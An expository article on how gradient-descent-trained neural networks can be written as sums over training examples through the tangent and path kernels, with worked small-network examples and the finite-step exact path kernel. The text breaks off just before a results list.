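# Kernel representations of trained neural networks: predictions as weighted sums over training data

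## What is a kernel machine?

A kernel machine is a prediction rule that keeps its training examples. To make a prediction for a new input, it computes the input's similarity to each stored example, multiplies each similarity by a number set during training, and adds the results. The best-known kind is the support-vector machine, a classifier that became popular in the 1990s. A neural network seems different because training turns the data into a long list of numbers, called parameters, after which predictions no longer require the data.

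Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed that when a network learns by gradient descent in very small steps, its prediction at any input equals its prediction before training plus a sum with one term for each training example. Each term contains a measure of similarity between the input and that example, which he named the path kernel. The path kernel accumulates another similarity measure, the tangent kernel, during training. Whether the sum counts as a kernel machine depends on the definition, which comes from an older and simpler theory.

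### Gradient descent

A model is a function f(x; θ) that takes an input x, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a number, the prediction. The parameters θ are the model's adjustable numbers. The training data are N pairs (x_i, y_i), each an input and its label, the answer the model should give. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from its label. A common choice is half the squared error, ½(f(x_i; θ) − y_i)². The training loss is the sum of the losses over the N examples.

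Training adjusts θ to make the loss small, and it needs two derivatives to do so. The loss derivative of an example is the rate at which its loss changes as the model's output on it changes. For half the squared error this is just prediction minus label. The parameter gradient ∇f(x; θ) is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the prediction at x changes as that parameter changes. Gradient descent starts from some initial θ and repeats the step

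θ ← θ − η Σ_i (loss derivative of example i) × ∇f(x_i; θ),

where the learning rate η is a small positive number. So every step moves the parameters by a weighted sum of the examples' parameter gradients.

### Kernels and feature maps

A feature map is a rule that turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called a feature vector. A kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors, K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), computed by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) introduces kernels this way, as measures of similarity between inputs of any type, including inputs that are not numbers.

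K can be much easier to compute than φ. Take inputs with two coordinates (u, v) and the feature map (u², √2·uv, v²). The inner product of the feature vectors for (u, v) and (u′, v′) is (uu′ + vv′)², the square of the ordinary dot product, so we can compute it without computing the three features. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2) corresponds to infinitely many features, but computing it takes only one exponential. Machine-learning researchers call this substitution of K for explicit features the kernel trick.

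For N training inputs, the values K(x_i, x_j) form an N × N table called the Gram matrix, also written K. This matrix must be symmetric and positive semi-definite. The second requirement means that the sum Σ_ij c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) is never negative for any numbers c_1, …, c_N. Inner products meet it because the sum is then the squared length of the vector Σ_i c_i φ(x_i). Conversely, Hofmann and colleagues, who call the same property "positive definite", explain that any function that meets both requirements on every finite set of inputs is an inner product in some feature space.

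A table with 1s on the diagonal and 2s elsewhere cannot come from a kernel. With two inputs and c = (1, −1), the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is 1 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −2, but a kernel requires it to be nonnegative. In this table, two inputs are more similar to each other than either is to itself, which is impossible for inner products of feature vectors. The sum of two kernels is a kernel, and so is a kernel multiplied by a positive number, but a kernel multiplied by a negative number generally is not.

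### The kernel machine and its three conditions

Call the input at which someone wants a prediction the query. A kernel machine predicts at the query x by

f(x) = b + Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i).

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, spell out what the symbols must satisfy:

1. K is symmetric and positive semi-definite.
2. The coefficients a_i do not depend on the query.
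3. The offset b is a constant, the same for every query.

The formula restricts which functions f can be only if the coefficients and the offset don't depend on the query. If b could vary with the query, any function would fit, because b(x) could equal that function while every a_i was zero. If the coefficients could vary, any function would also fit, because one example x₁ whose similarity to the query is never zero could have the coefficient (f(x) − b)/K(x, x₁) while all the others were zero. A sum with query-dependent coefficients can still be true and informative, but the information has to come from how the coefficients are derived, since such a sum exists for any function.

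The condition on K ensures that there is a feature space in which the machine is a linear function, b + v·φ(x), with v = Σ_i a_i φ(x_i). The theory of linear fitting therefore applies to kernel machines.

### Linear regression as a kernel machine

The simplest model, f(x; w) = w·x with the weights w as its only parameters, has this form. Its gradient with respect to w is x, so if the loss is half the squared error, each gradient step subtracts η Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i) x_i from w. If w starts at zero, every step adds multiples of the training inputs, so w is always a sum Σ_i a_i x_i. The prediction is then Σ_i a_i (x_i·x), which makes the model a kernel machine with the dot product as its kernel and an offset of zero.

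Suppose there are two examples, x₁ = (1, 0, 1) with label 3 and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with label 0, and let η = ½. At w = 0 both predictions are 0, so the loss derivatives are −3 and 0, and the first step gives w = 1.5·x₁. This fits x₁ exactly, but it also raises the prediction at x₂ from 0 to 1.5 because the two inputs share their third coordinate. The second step subtracts 0.75·x₂, which returns the prediction at x₂ to 0 but lowers the prediction at x₁ to 2.25. Later steps keep alternating between the two examples, with smaller corrections each time.

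| Steps taken | a₁ | a₂ | Prediction at x₁ | Prediction at x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.875 | −0.75 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Limit | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

In the limit, w = 2x₁ − x₂ = (2, −1, 1). The query (2, 0, 1) has dot products of 3 with x₁ and 1 with x₂, so the prediction is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. Computing w·x directly also gives 5.

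One can also find the coefficients a for an exact fit without the steps, by solving Ka = y. Here the Gram matrix K has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) derives the kernel trick this way.

The weights (3, 0, 0) also fit both examples, but they predict 6 at the query instead of 5. Gradient descent from zero cannot reach them because no combination of x₁ and x₂ equals (3, 0, 0). It finds the shorter solution, with squared length 6 instead of 9. *Fit without fear* (2021) gives the general argument that the weights remain combinations of the training inputs throughout training, and that the only exact fit of this form is the shortest of all exact fits.

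The prediction also depends on the initial weights. If training starts from w = (1, 1, −1), which is at right angles to both training inputs, the initial predictions on the examples are still 0 and every step is the same as before, but training now ends at (3, 0, 0). The model predicts 6 at the query, of which 5 comes from the two examples and 1 from the initial weights. The contribution from the initial weights is an offset equal to their dot product with the query, so it varies with the query. Even a linear model therefore violates the condition on b unless its output before training is the same for every input.

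In this example, the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels but not a weighted average. With training from zero, the prediction at the query is (5/3)·3 + (−1/3)·0, so one weight is negative and the two do not sum to one. The popular description of a kernel method as predicting by a weighted average of the labels of nearby points is therefore only a loose one. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an introduction written in a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, offers it as an intuition. In the sum over labels, x₂ contributes nothing because its label is 0, while in the sum over coefficients it contributes −1. Both sums give the exact prediction. The contributions differ because a₂ comes from the corrections that training made at x₂, which were necessary because of the label of x₁.

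### Kernel ridge regression

An exact fit is not always wise. Labels contain noise, and when two training inputs are nearly identical, solving Ka = y can produce enormous coefficients that almost cancel. Kernel ridge regression takes a kernel that someone has already chosen and looks for the coefficients that minimise

Σ_i (y_i − Σ_j a_j K(x_i, x_j))² + λ Σ_ij a_i a_j K(x_i, x_j).

The first part is the squared error. The second is λ, a positive number, times the squared length of v, the weight vector in feature space. The solution has a closed form,

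a = (K + λI)⁻¹ y,

where I is the identity matrix. *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* (2026), a review that covers the classical method as well, gives the reason this always works: adding λ to the diagonal of a positive semi-definite matrix makes it invertible, and a larger λ makes the computation more stable. In the two-point example with λ = 1, the coefficients shrink from 2 and −1 to 1.125 and −0.375. The model no longer fits the first label (it predicts 1.875 instead of 3), and its prediction at the query drops from 5 to 3.

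The formula is ordinary ridge regression in disguise. Stack the training inputs' feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ, so that K = ΦΦᵀ. Ridge regression on the features gives v = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy. An identity spelled out in *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026),

(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

turns this into v = Φᵀa, with the same a as above. (To check it, multiply both sides by ΦᵀΦ + λI on the left and by ΦΦᵀ + λI on the right.) The matrix to invert has one row per feature on the left side and one row per example on the right. If the features are a network's parameter gradients, there is one feature for every parameter, and the version with one row per example is usually the only practical one.

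Some authors average the squared errors instead of summing them, which replaces λ with Nλ in the closed form. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) use the average in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. They show that when λ equals the variance of the label noise divided by N, the predictions equal the mean predictions of Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method that uses K as a prior covariance. One can also fit an offset b without penalising it. For this case, the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the best b as the average label minus the average of the kernel sum over the training inputs.

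The kernel has to be chosen separately, and the choice strongly affects test error. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports results for exact kernel fits on two standard image datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the test error was 1.2% without preprocessing and 0.6% after a fixed wavelet transform of the images. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels had a test error of 46%. Using features from a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters reduced the error to 17%, and adding a ridge penalty reduced it to 15%. Memory also limits exact fits, because the storage needed for the Gram matrix grows with the square of the number of examples. The MNIST matrix took 30 gigabytes.

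### Why deep networks seemed not to fit

In all these cases a person picked the feature map, and training only decided how to weight the features. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, distinguish deep networks from kernel models because a deep network's inner layers also compute features, and gradient descent changes those layers along with the final weights. They calculate how one gradient step changes the similarities inside a very wide network without nonlinearities. If K is the table of (rescaled) dot products between the inputs and y is the vector of labels, each layer's table starts as K and becomes K + c·(Ky)(Ky)ᵀ, where c grows with the square of the learning rate and is 14 times as large in the third layer as in the first. The similarities now depend on the labels, so two inputs that both resemble positively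 labelled examples become more alike. A kernel chosen before seeing the labels could not produce this change.

How much a fixed kernel loses by this depends on the task. On CIFAR10, the 15% error with random filters was close to the error of about 14% that *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports for a small Inception network, also trained without artificially varied copies of the images. On other tasks, the loss can be much larger. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that a two-layer network can efficiently learn certain families of logical rules for any distribution of inputs, while a linear predictor on any fixed feature map would need a number of features that grows faster than every power of the network's training time. Depth also seemed to be an obstacle. Domingos points out that a kernel machine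 amounts to a network with one hidden layer, and that deep networks can represent some functions exponentially more compactly than shallow ones.

Barzilai's theorem applies to feature maps fixed before training. It does not rule out kernels such as Domingos's path kernel, which is built after training from the gradients along a particular run.

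## How does gradient descent turn a network into a sum over its training examples?

Domingos's short proof applies the chain rule twice and then adds up the small changes in the model's output over training. The model's output only has to change smoothly with its parameters, so the proof covers both deep networks and linear regression.

### Gradient flow

Write L(θ) for the training loss, so that a gradient-descent step changes the parameters by −η∇L(θ). Now imagine a clock that advances by η at every step, so that the parameters move by −∇L(θ) per unit of time. If η shrinks towards zero while the total time T stays fixed, the number of steps T/η grows and the path approaches a smooth curve θ_t with

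dθ_t/dt = −∇L(θ_t).

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Practical training takes finite steps, so it only approximates gradient flow. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) goes through the proof line by line and adds a condition on the network that excludes ReLU, the popular activation function max(0, z), because its derivative jumps at zero.

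### The tangent kernel

Fix a query x and ask how fast the prediction there changes during training. The prediction depends on time only through the parameters, so by the chain rule

df(x; θ_t)/dt = ∇f(x; θ_t)·dθ_t/dt = −∇f(x; θ_t)·∇L(θ_t).

The training examples enter through ∇L. Let g_i(t) be the loss derivative of example i at time t. A second use of the chain rule gives

∇L(θ_t) = Σ_i g_i(t) ∇f(x_i; θ_t).

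Substituting this into the previous line gives

df(x; θ_t)/dt = −Σ_i g_i(t) K_t(x, x_i), where K_t(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_t)·∇f(x′; θ_t).

K_t is the tangent kernel at time t, and its feature vectors are the model's parameter gradients. The kernel is large for two inputs when parameter changes that raise the prediction at one also raise it at the other. If the prediction on example i is too low, g_i is negative, and training on that example raises the prediction at every query whose tangent kernel with x_i is positive.

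Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this kernel two years before Domingos's theorem. They wanted to study training through the predictions instead of the parameters, since common losses are convex in the predictions (they have no false minima) but usually not in the parameters. One of their results follows in a line from the equation above. The training loss changes at the rate

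dL/dt = Σ_i g_i(t) df(x_i; θ_t)/dt = −Σ_ij g_i(t) g_j(t) K_t(x_i, x_j),

and the double sum cannot be negative because K_t is positive semi-definite. The loss therefore never rises under gradient flow. Jacot and colleagues also pointed out that in a network of ordinary size the kernel is random at the start, because the initial parameters are random, and that it varies during training. It stays constant only in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

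At each moment of training, the prediction's rate of change has the strict form of a kernel machine, with kernel K_t, coefficients −g_i(t) that are the same for every query, and zero offset. Courtois and colleagues regard this as what the proof really establishes. The complications come from adding up these rates over training, because the kernel machine is different at each moment.

### Adding up over time

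Integrating the speed from 0 to T gives the total change in the prediction:

f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ_0) − Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ g_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt.

The first term, the offset, is the untrained model's output at the query. Each remaining term is one training example's contribution. Under gradient flow, the equation is exact for any query, any stopping time and any training labels.

Guo, He and Morel (2026) also state Domingos's theorem in this form in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, with a factor 1/N in front of the sum because they average the loss over the examples. A learning rate that changes during training adds only a time-dependent weight inside the integral.

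The integral can start at any saved state of the model, and the offset is then the model's output in that state. If a network is trained on one dataset and then another, starting the integral at the switch gives a sum over the second dataset alone, and the offset contains everything learned earlier.

Evaluating the sum requires the training data and a record of the parameters θ_t along the whole training path, because the gradients at the query and at every training example depend on θ_t.

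### A network with three parameters

A two-layer network with a two-coordinate input illustrates every quantity in the formula. The first layer computes w·x, where w = (w₁, w₂), and the second multiplies the result by a single number a, so f(x) = a(w·x). The output is linear in the input but not in the parameters, because a multiplies w. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) uses the same network, with inputs of any dimension, as a minimal model of how features change during training.

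The derivative of f with respect to a is w·x, and its gradient with respect to w is ax. The tangent kernel is therefore

K(x, x′) = (w·x)(w·x′) + a² x·x′.

The first part comes from the shared parameter a and the second from the weights w. Kunin and colleagues give a slightly more general form of the same kernel, in which the two layers have separate learning rates, and these rates multiply the two parts.

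In this example, training starts from a = 0.5 and w = (0.5, 1). The only training point is (1, 0), with label 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The initial prediction on the training point is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The initial prediction at the query point (0, 1) is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Gradient flow on these three parameters has an exact solution. The weight w₂ never moves, because the second coordinate of the training input is zero. For the other two, one can use a conservation law that Kunin and colleagues derive: when both layers have the same learning rate, a² − ‖w‖² keeps its initial value throughout training. (Both a² and ‖w‖² change at the rate −2g·a(w·x₁), where g is the loss derivative and x₁ the training input.) Here that value is 0.25 − 1.25 = −1. Since w₂² stays at 1, a² − w₁² stays at 0, and a and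 w₁ remain equal. Calling their common value u, we have

du/dt = u(1 − u²), with solution u² = 1/(1 + 3e^(−2t)).

The prediction on the training point is u², which rises from 0.25 towards 1. The prediction at the query is a·w₂ = u, which rises from 0.5 towards 1.

The kernel formula gives the same answer. The tangent kernel between (0, 1) and (1, 0) is w₂w₁ + a²·0 = u, and the loss derivative is u² − 1, so by the formula the prediction at the query should rise at the rate (1 − u²)u, which equals du/dt.

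| Time t | Prediction at (1, 0) | Loss derivative | Tangent kernel between (0, 1) and (1, 0) | Rate of change at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | −0.750 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | −0.525 | 0.689 | 0.362 |
| 1 | 0.711 | −0.289 | 0.843 | 0.244 |
| 2 | 0.948 | −0.052 | 0.974 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.993 | −0.007 | 0.996 | 0.007 |

The last column integrates to 0.5 over all time, which is the full change from 0.5 to 1.0. The offset therefore contributes 0.5 to the sum, and the single training example contributes the other 0.5.

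The training point (1, 0) and the query (0, 1) have a dot product of zero, so in the linear regression of the previous section, training on the first could never have affected the prediction at the second. Here it doubles that prediction, because raising a to fit the training point scales up the response to every input. The first part of the tangent kernel, (w·x)(w·x′), accounts for this effect. Guo and colleagues observe that inputs that are far apart in the usual sense can be close in terms of the model's gradients, and vice versa.

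The table also shows why the contribution depends on the whole training path. The tangent kernel doubles during training while the loss derivative shrinks almost to zero. Over two thirds of the change at the query happens before t = 1, while the kernel is still growing. The contribution therefore can't be computed from the initial or final kernel without knowing when the corrections took place.

### The path kernel and its coefficients

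The integrated sum does not yet look like a kernel machine, since each term is an integral of a product instead of a coefficient times a kernel. Domingos gets the familiar form with an algebraic step. First define the path kernel as the tangent kernel accumulated over training,

P(x, x′) = ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, x′) dt.

Because sums of kernels are kernels, so is this integral. Then multiply and divide the term for example i by P(x, x_i). This gives

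f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ_0) + Σ_i a_i P(x, x_i), where a_i = −∫₀ᵀ g_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt / ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, x_i) dt.

In the theorem, the coefficient a_i is minus the weighted average of example i's loss derivative along the path, with the tangent kernel K_t(x, x_i) as the weight at each moment. Because these weights involve the query x, a_i generally depends on it too, which matters for whether the result is a kernel machine in the strict sense. Domingos acknowledges this dependence in *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, the slides for a talk on the theorem, and remarks that it comes in only through the kernels.

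For a linear model, the step leaves each coefficient a_i the same for every query. The gradient of w·x with respect to w is always x, so the tangent kernel stays fixed at x·x′ during training and the path kernel is T times that. The kernel then cancels from the average, and a_i is the negative of the unweighted time average of the loss derivative.

When the tangent kernel changes during training, the word "average" can mislead. An ordinary weighted average has no negative weights, but the tangent kernel between two different inputs can be negative. In the small network, for example, the tangent kernel between the query (1, −1.7) and the training point is 2u² − 1.7u. This is negative until about t = 1, while the corrections are large, and positive afterwards, when they are small. At T = 3, the path kernel is 0.21 but the prediction has fallen by 0.10, so the coefficient must be about −0.49,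 even though the quantity supposedly being averaged, minus the loss derivative, stays between 0.007 and 0.75 for the entire run. At a query near (1, −1.78), the path kernel is exactly zero but the prediction still falls by 0.14, so no coefficient can make the product correct. The integrated sum avoids this problem because it involves no division.

Leaving the loss derivative inside the integral avoids the division. Domingos also mentions this version, in which every coefficient is −1, and calls the integral of g_i(t)K_t(x, x_i) a loss-weighted path kernel. It is not a kernel in the usual sense, because the weight g_i belongs to the training example and not to the query, so swapping the two inputs changes the value. Courtois and colleagues prefer to stop before the division for a different reason. They find the query-dependent coefficients hard to interpret, whereas the integral is easier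 to explain. At each moment in training, the query's similarity to each training input is weighted by the current error on that example.

### Why the split depends on when training stops

Even where the division is safe, the coefficient and the path kernel are less stable than their product. When the training point (1, 0) is its own query, the tangent kernel is w₁² + a² = 2u², which grows from 0.5 to 2. The path kernel up to time T is ln((e^(2T) + 3)/4), and the coefficient is the change in the prediction divided by the path kernel. The table compares two stopping times for this query and for (0, 1).

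| Query | T | Path kernel | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 4.62 | 0.161 | 0.743 |
| (1, 0) | 6 | 10.61 | 0.071 | 0.750 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 2.60 | 0.191 | 0.496 |
| (0, 1) | 6 | 5.59 | 0.089 | 0.500 |

Between T = 3 and T = 6 the network hardly changes, because the error on its only training example is already below 0.01. But the tangent kernel of that example with itself stays near 2, so the path kernel keeps growing by about 2 per unit of time, and the coefficient must fall to compensate. If training continued forever, the path kernel would grow without limit, the coefficient would go to zero, and the contribution would settle at 0.75.

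Courtois and colleagues make the dependence explicit in their proof by writing the coefficients as functions of both the query and the stopping time. This matters when comparing similarities from a path kernel, because a larger value in one run than in another may only mean that the first run continued training for longer after it had fitted the data. A larger coefficient may likewise only reflect that extra training, rather than an example that was harder to fit.

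Dividing the path kernel by T stops it from growing without limit. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (Incudini, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) averages the tangent kernels over training in this way for models that run on quantum computers. In the small network, the averaged kernel of the training point with itself is 1.54 at T = 3 and 1.77 at T = 6, and it approaches 2. The corresponding coefficients are 0.482 and 0.424, and they approach 0.375. Both factors converge slowly, and their limits put nearly all the weight on the kernel after learning has finished. With or without the division by T, the contribution is more reliable than either factor because it stops changing when the prediction does.

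### Penalties on the weights

Training often includes a penalty on large parameters, such as (λ/2)‖θ‖² added to the loss. This gives gradient flow an extra term −λθ_t, which changes the prediction at the rate −λ∇f(x; θ_t)·θ_t. Because the penalty is not a loss on any training example, Domingos adds the integral of this rate to the offset.

For many networks the extra term has a simple form. If multiplying all parameters by a positive number α multiplies the output by α^k, then ∇f(x; θ)·θ = k f(x; θ). *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization* (Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, 2020) uses this identity to show that the penalty pulls every prediction towards zero at the rate λk f(x; θ_t). The small network has k = 2 because each of its two layers contributes a factor of α. If a network's output does not depend on the overall scale of its parameters, k is 0 and the penalty has no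 direct effect on the predictions, although it still shrinks the parameters.

Because the pull is proportional to the prediction itself, one can solve the equation in another way:

f(x; θ_T) = e^(−kλT) f(x; θ_0) − Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ e^(−kλ(T−t)) g_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt.

*On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) derives this form for a penalty on the last layer only, where k = 1. The untrained model's output and the effects of early corrections both decay exponentially. With λ = 0.1 and T = 10, 37% of the initial output remains.

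The two versions give the same prediction but credit the examples differently. If the small network is trained for a very long time with a small penalty (λ between 0 and 0.75), w₂ decays to zero because no example supports it, and so does the prediction at (0, 1). In Domingos's version, the training point keeps a positive contribution at this query and a negative offset cancels it, while in Chen and colleagues' version both go to zero. Chen and colleagues' version seems better for finding out which examples support the present prediction, since it does not credit an example with a change that the penalty has since undone.

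### Models with several outputs

A classifier usually has one output per class, and the derivation goes through with more indices. Each training example now has a loss derivative g_ij for each output j, and the tangent kernel of two inputs is a matrix with one entry for each pair of outputs:

K_t,kj(x, x′) = ∇f_k(x; θ_t)·∇f_j(x′; θ_t).

Output k at the query changes at the rate −Σ_i Σ_j K_t,kj(x, x_i) g_ij(t). With ten classes, each pair of inputs has a 10 × 10 matrix of kernel values. Bell and colleagues' algorithm computes this matrix for each training example and multiplies it by the example's loss derivatives, which gives one number for each example and output.

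The entries with k different from j let an error on one class affect the score of another. Suppose the small network has two outputs, a(w·x) and a(v·x), which share the parameter a. The kernel entry that links the first output at x to the second output at x′ is (w·x)(v·x′). If the second output is too low at x′, training raises or lowers a, which changes the first output at other inputs too. This interaction disappears in the infinitely wide networks of Jacot and colleagues, where the matrix becomes a single number times the identity and each output responds only to its own loss derivatives. At ordinary widths, a picture of a cat can contribute to the "dog" score through the "cat" output's error, so a contribution for a classifier has to specify which output it explains.

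## Does the sum stay exact when training takes finite steps?

The sum over training examples is exact under gradient flow, but a record of a real training run contains only the parameters before and after each step. The simplest way to compute the sum from such a record is to replace the integral over time with a sum over steps, taking every gradient at the start of its step:

f(x; θ_S) ≈ f(x; θ_0) − η Σ_s Σ_i g_i(s) ∇f(x; θ_s)·∇f(x_i; θ_s).

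Here θ_s denotes the parameters after s steps, S the total number of steps, and g_i(s) the loss derivative of example i at θ_s. The formula becomes exact as the learning rate η goes to zero. At any fixed learning rate it generally has an error, which Bell and colleagues found a way to remove.

### The error in a single step

The same network, f(x) = a(w·x), starts from a = 0.5 and w = (0.5, 1) and trains on the single example (1, 0) with label 1. This time it takes one gradient step with η = 0.4. The loss derivative is −0.75, and the parameter gradient at the training input is 0.5 for a, 0.5 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. The step therefore adds 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.15 to both a and w₁, raising each to 0.65. At the query (1, 0), the prediction rises from 0.25 to 0.65² = 0.4225, a change of 0.1725.

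The start-of-step formula gives a smaller estimated change, 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.15, where 0.5 is the tangent kernel of (1, 0) with itself before the step. The missing 0.0225 is 0.15 × 0.15, the product of the changes in a and w₁. The prediction becomes more sensitive to each of these parameters as the other grows, and a gradient from the start of the step cannot include this effect.

The size of the error depends on the query. At (0, 1) the prediction is a·w₂, and the step does not change w₂, so the start-of-step formula gives the exact increase of 0.15.

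In this network, the missing part of a step is proportional to η². Halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter but doubles the number of steps needed for the same training time, so the total error roughly halves. The errors accumulate because a and w₁ always rise together, which makes each step's missing product positive. If training continues until the true prediction at (1, 0) reaches 1, the start-of-step sum gives 0.938 with η = 0.4 and 0.994 with η = 0.04.

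Bell and colleagues bound the difference between the two gradients by the learning rate times a Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply the model responds to changes in its parameters. The bound explains why the error vanishes as the steps shrink, but it is little help in judging a particular run because the constant for a real network is usually unknown. For ReLU networks, no constant limits how fast the gradient changes, because their parameter gradients jump.

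### Averaging the query's gradient along the step

A gradient step moves the parameters from θ_s to θ_{s+1}, and we can join the two by a straight line with points θ_s(r) = θ_s + r(θ_{s+1} − θ_s), where r runs from 0 to 1. Training never evaluates the network between the endpoints, but anyone who has saved both endpoints can do so afterwards. By the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus,

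f(x; θ_{s+1}) − f(x; θ_s) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x; θ_s(r))·(θ_{s+1} − θ_s) dr.

The displacement θ_{s+1} − θ_s is the same for every r, and the update rule gives it exactly as −η Σ_i g_i(s) ∇f(x_i; θ_s). Substituting this gives

f(x; θ_{s+1}) − f(x; θ_s) = −η Σ_i g_i(s) E_s(x, x_i),

where E_s(x, x_i) = [∫₀¹ ∇f(x; θ_s(r)) dr]·∇f(x_i; θ_s).

E_s is the exact path kernel for step s. When we add up the steps, all the intermediate predictions cancel, and what remains is

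f(x; θ_S) = f(x; θ_0) − η Σ_s Σ_i g_i(s) E_s(x, x_i).

The derivation uses no approximations, so the formula holds for any network width and any learning rate, even one so large that training goes badly.

The two gradients inside E_s get different treatment because they do different jobs. The training gradients determined where the parameters went, and gradient descent computed them once, at the start of the step. The query's gradient describes how the prediction responded along the way. In the example, the query's gradient with respect to both a and w₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.65 during the step, with an average of 0.575. Averaging the training gradient as well would spoil the result:

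| Gradients in the kernel | Kernel value | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the start of the step | 0.500 | 0.1500 |
| Query averaged, training at the start | 0.575 | 0.1725 |
| Both averaged along the step | 0.665 | 0.1995 |
| Actual change | | 0.1725 |

Gradient flow lasting 0.4 units of time would have raised the prediction by 0.1759. The exact path kernel does not reproduce that number either, and it shouldn't, because it describes the training that took place rather than the gradient flow that the training approximates.

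Bell and colleagues need extra conditions to prove that the formula is a kernel machine in the strict sense, which is a separate question from whether the sum is exact. To keep the offset constant, they set the final layer's initial weights to zero, so a classifier with three classes starts with a log-probability of log(1/3), about −1.10, for each class. The sum itself does not need a constant offset. Bell's 2024 dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, replaces the constant with the untrained network's output at the query, so the formula also covers ordinary random initialisation.

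The gradients of ReLU networks jump wherever the input to a unit crosses zero. The output is still continuous in the parameters, so one can split the segment at these crossings and apply the theorem to each piece. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025), which extends the exact path kernel to other training methods, follows the usual practice of assigning the gradient a suitable value at the crossing points.

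### Other paths between the same two points

The straight line is a natural choice, but Bell and colleagues point out that moving along one parameter axis at a time would give the same predictions. The total change depends only on the endpoints, though each example's share of it can depend on the path.

Adding a second training example, (0, 1) with label 0.6, to the small network's training data shows this. The network predicts 0.5 there, so the loss derivative is −0.1, and the example adds 0.04 to a. The prediction at the query (1, 0) now rises by 0.1985 in total. The second example's share of this rise is 0.023 along the straight line, 0.020 if a moves to its new value before w₁ does, and 0.026 if w₁ moves first. The first example's share changes by the opposite amount, so the total stays the same. An exact total therefore doesn't by itself determine how much of the prediction belongs to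 each example. The differences shrink with smaller steps because the query's gradient changes less within each step.

### The algorithm

Bell and colleagues turn the formula into a procedure for one query:

1. Train the network and save the parameters before the first step and after every step.
2. Compute the offset, f(x; θ_0).
3. For each step s, load θ_s and compute the parameter gradient and the loss derivative of every training example.
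4. Divide the segment from θ_s to θ_{s+1} into m equal parts, compute the query's gradient at the beginning of each part, and average the m results.
5. Take the inner product of this average with each training gradient, and multiply it by −η times the example's loss derivative. The result is the example's share of the change in this step.
6. Add up each example's shares over all steps, then add the totals and the offset.

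Their version also divides by the number of examples, which corresponds to training on the mean loss.

The final sum must equal the prediction the network gives when run normally, so comparing the two tests the procedure. If the code and the training record are correct, any discrepancy must come from rounding or from using too few integration points in the fourth step.

With m = 1, the procedure is the start-of-step formula. In the example it gives 0.15 for m = 1, 0.17025 for m = 10 and 0.17228 for m = 100, against the true 0.1725. The error is 0.0225/m. It shrinks this slowly because the procedure samples the gradient at the start of each part of the segment, and the gradient rises along the segment. Sampling at the middle would give 0.1725 with a single point, since the gradient in this network changes linearly along the segment. For larger networks with smooth activations, midpoints should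 also need far fewer evaluations for the same accuracy, though the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient would reduce the advantage.

### Tests on small classifiers

Bell and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with 100 dimensions and three classes. They drew each class from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The class centres differ only in their first two coordinates, which are (1, 4), (4, 1) and (5, 5). The network had one hidden layer of ReLU units, and every gradient step used the whole training set. With 100 integration points, the sum matched the network's outputs to within machine precision, and a plot for 100 test points shows close agreement. At m = 100, a sum that samples the beginning of each part still contains about a hundredth of the start-of-step error, so agreement this close suggests that the steps were already small.

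Their other test used a convolutional ReLU network trained on the MNIST digits, again with full-batch steps and a saved copy of the parameters after each one. They compared the network's predictions with sums based on 1, 10 and 200 integration points. The single-point sum, which corresponds to the earlier approximations of Domingos's path kernel, did not match the network well, and an accurate match required careful integration. They report the comparison in plots, without an average error, so the experiment establishes that the start-of-step formula can fail on a real image classifier but doesn't measure how large the failure is in general.

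Eichin and colleagues supply numbers for three other networks. They measured how often the class predicted by the sum agreed with the class predicted by the network itself:

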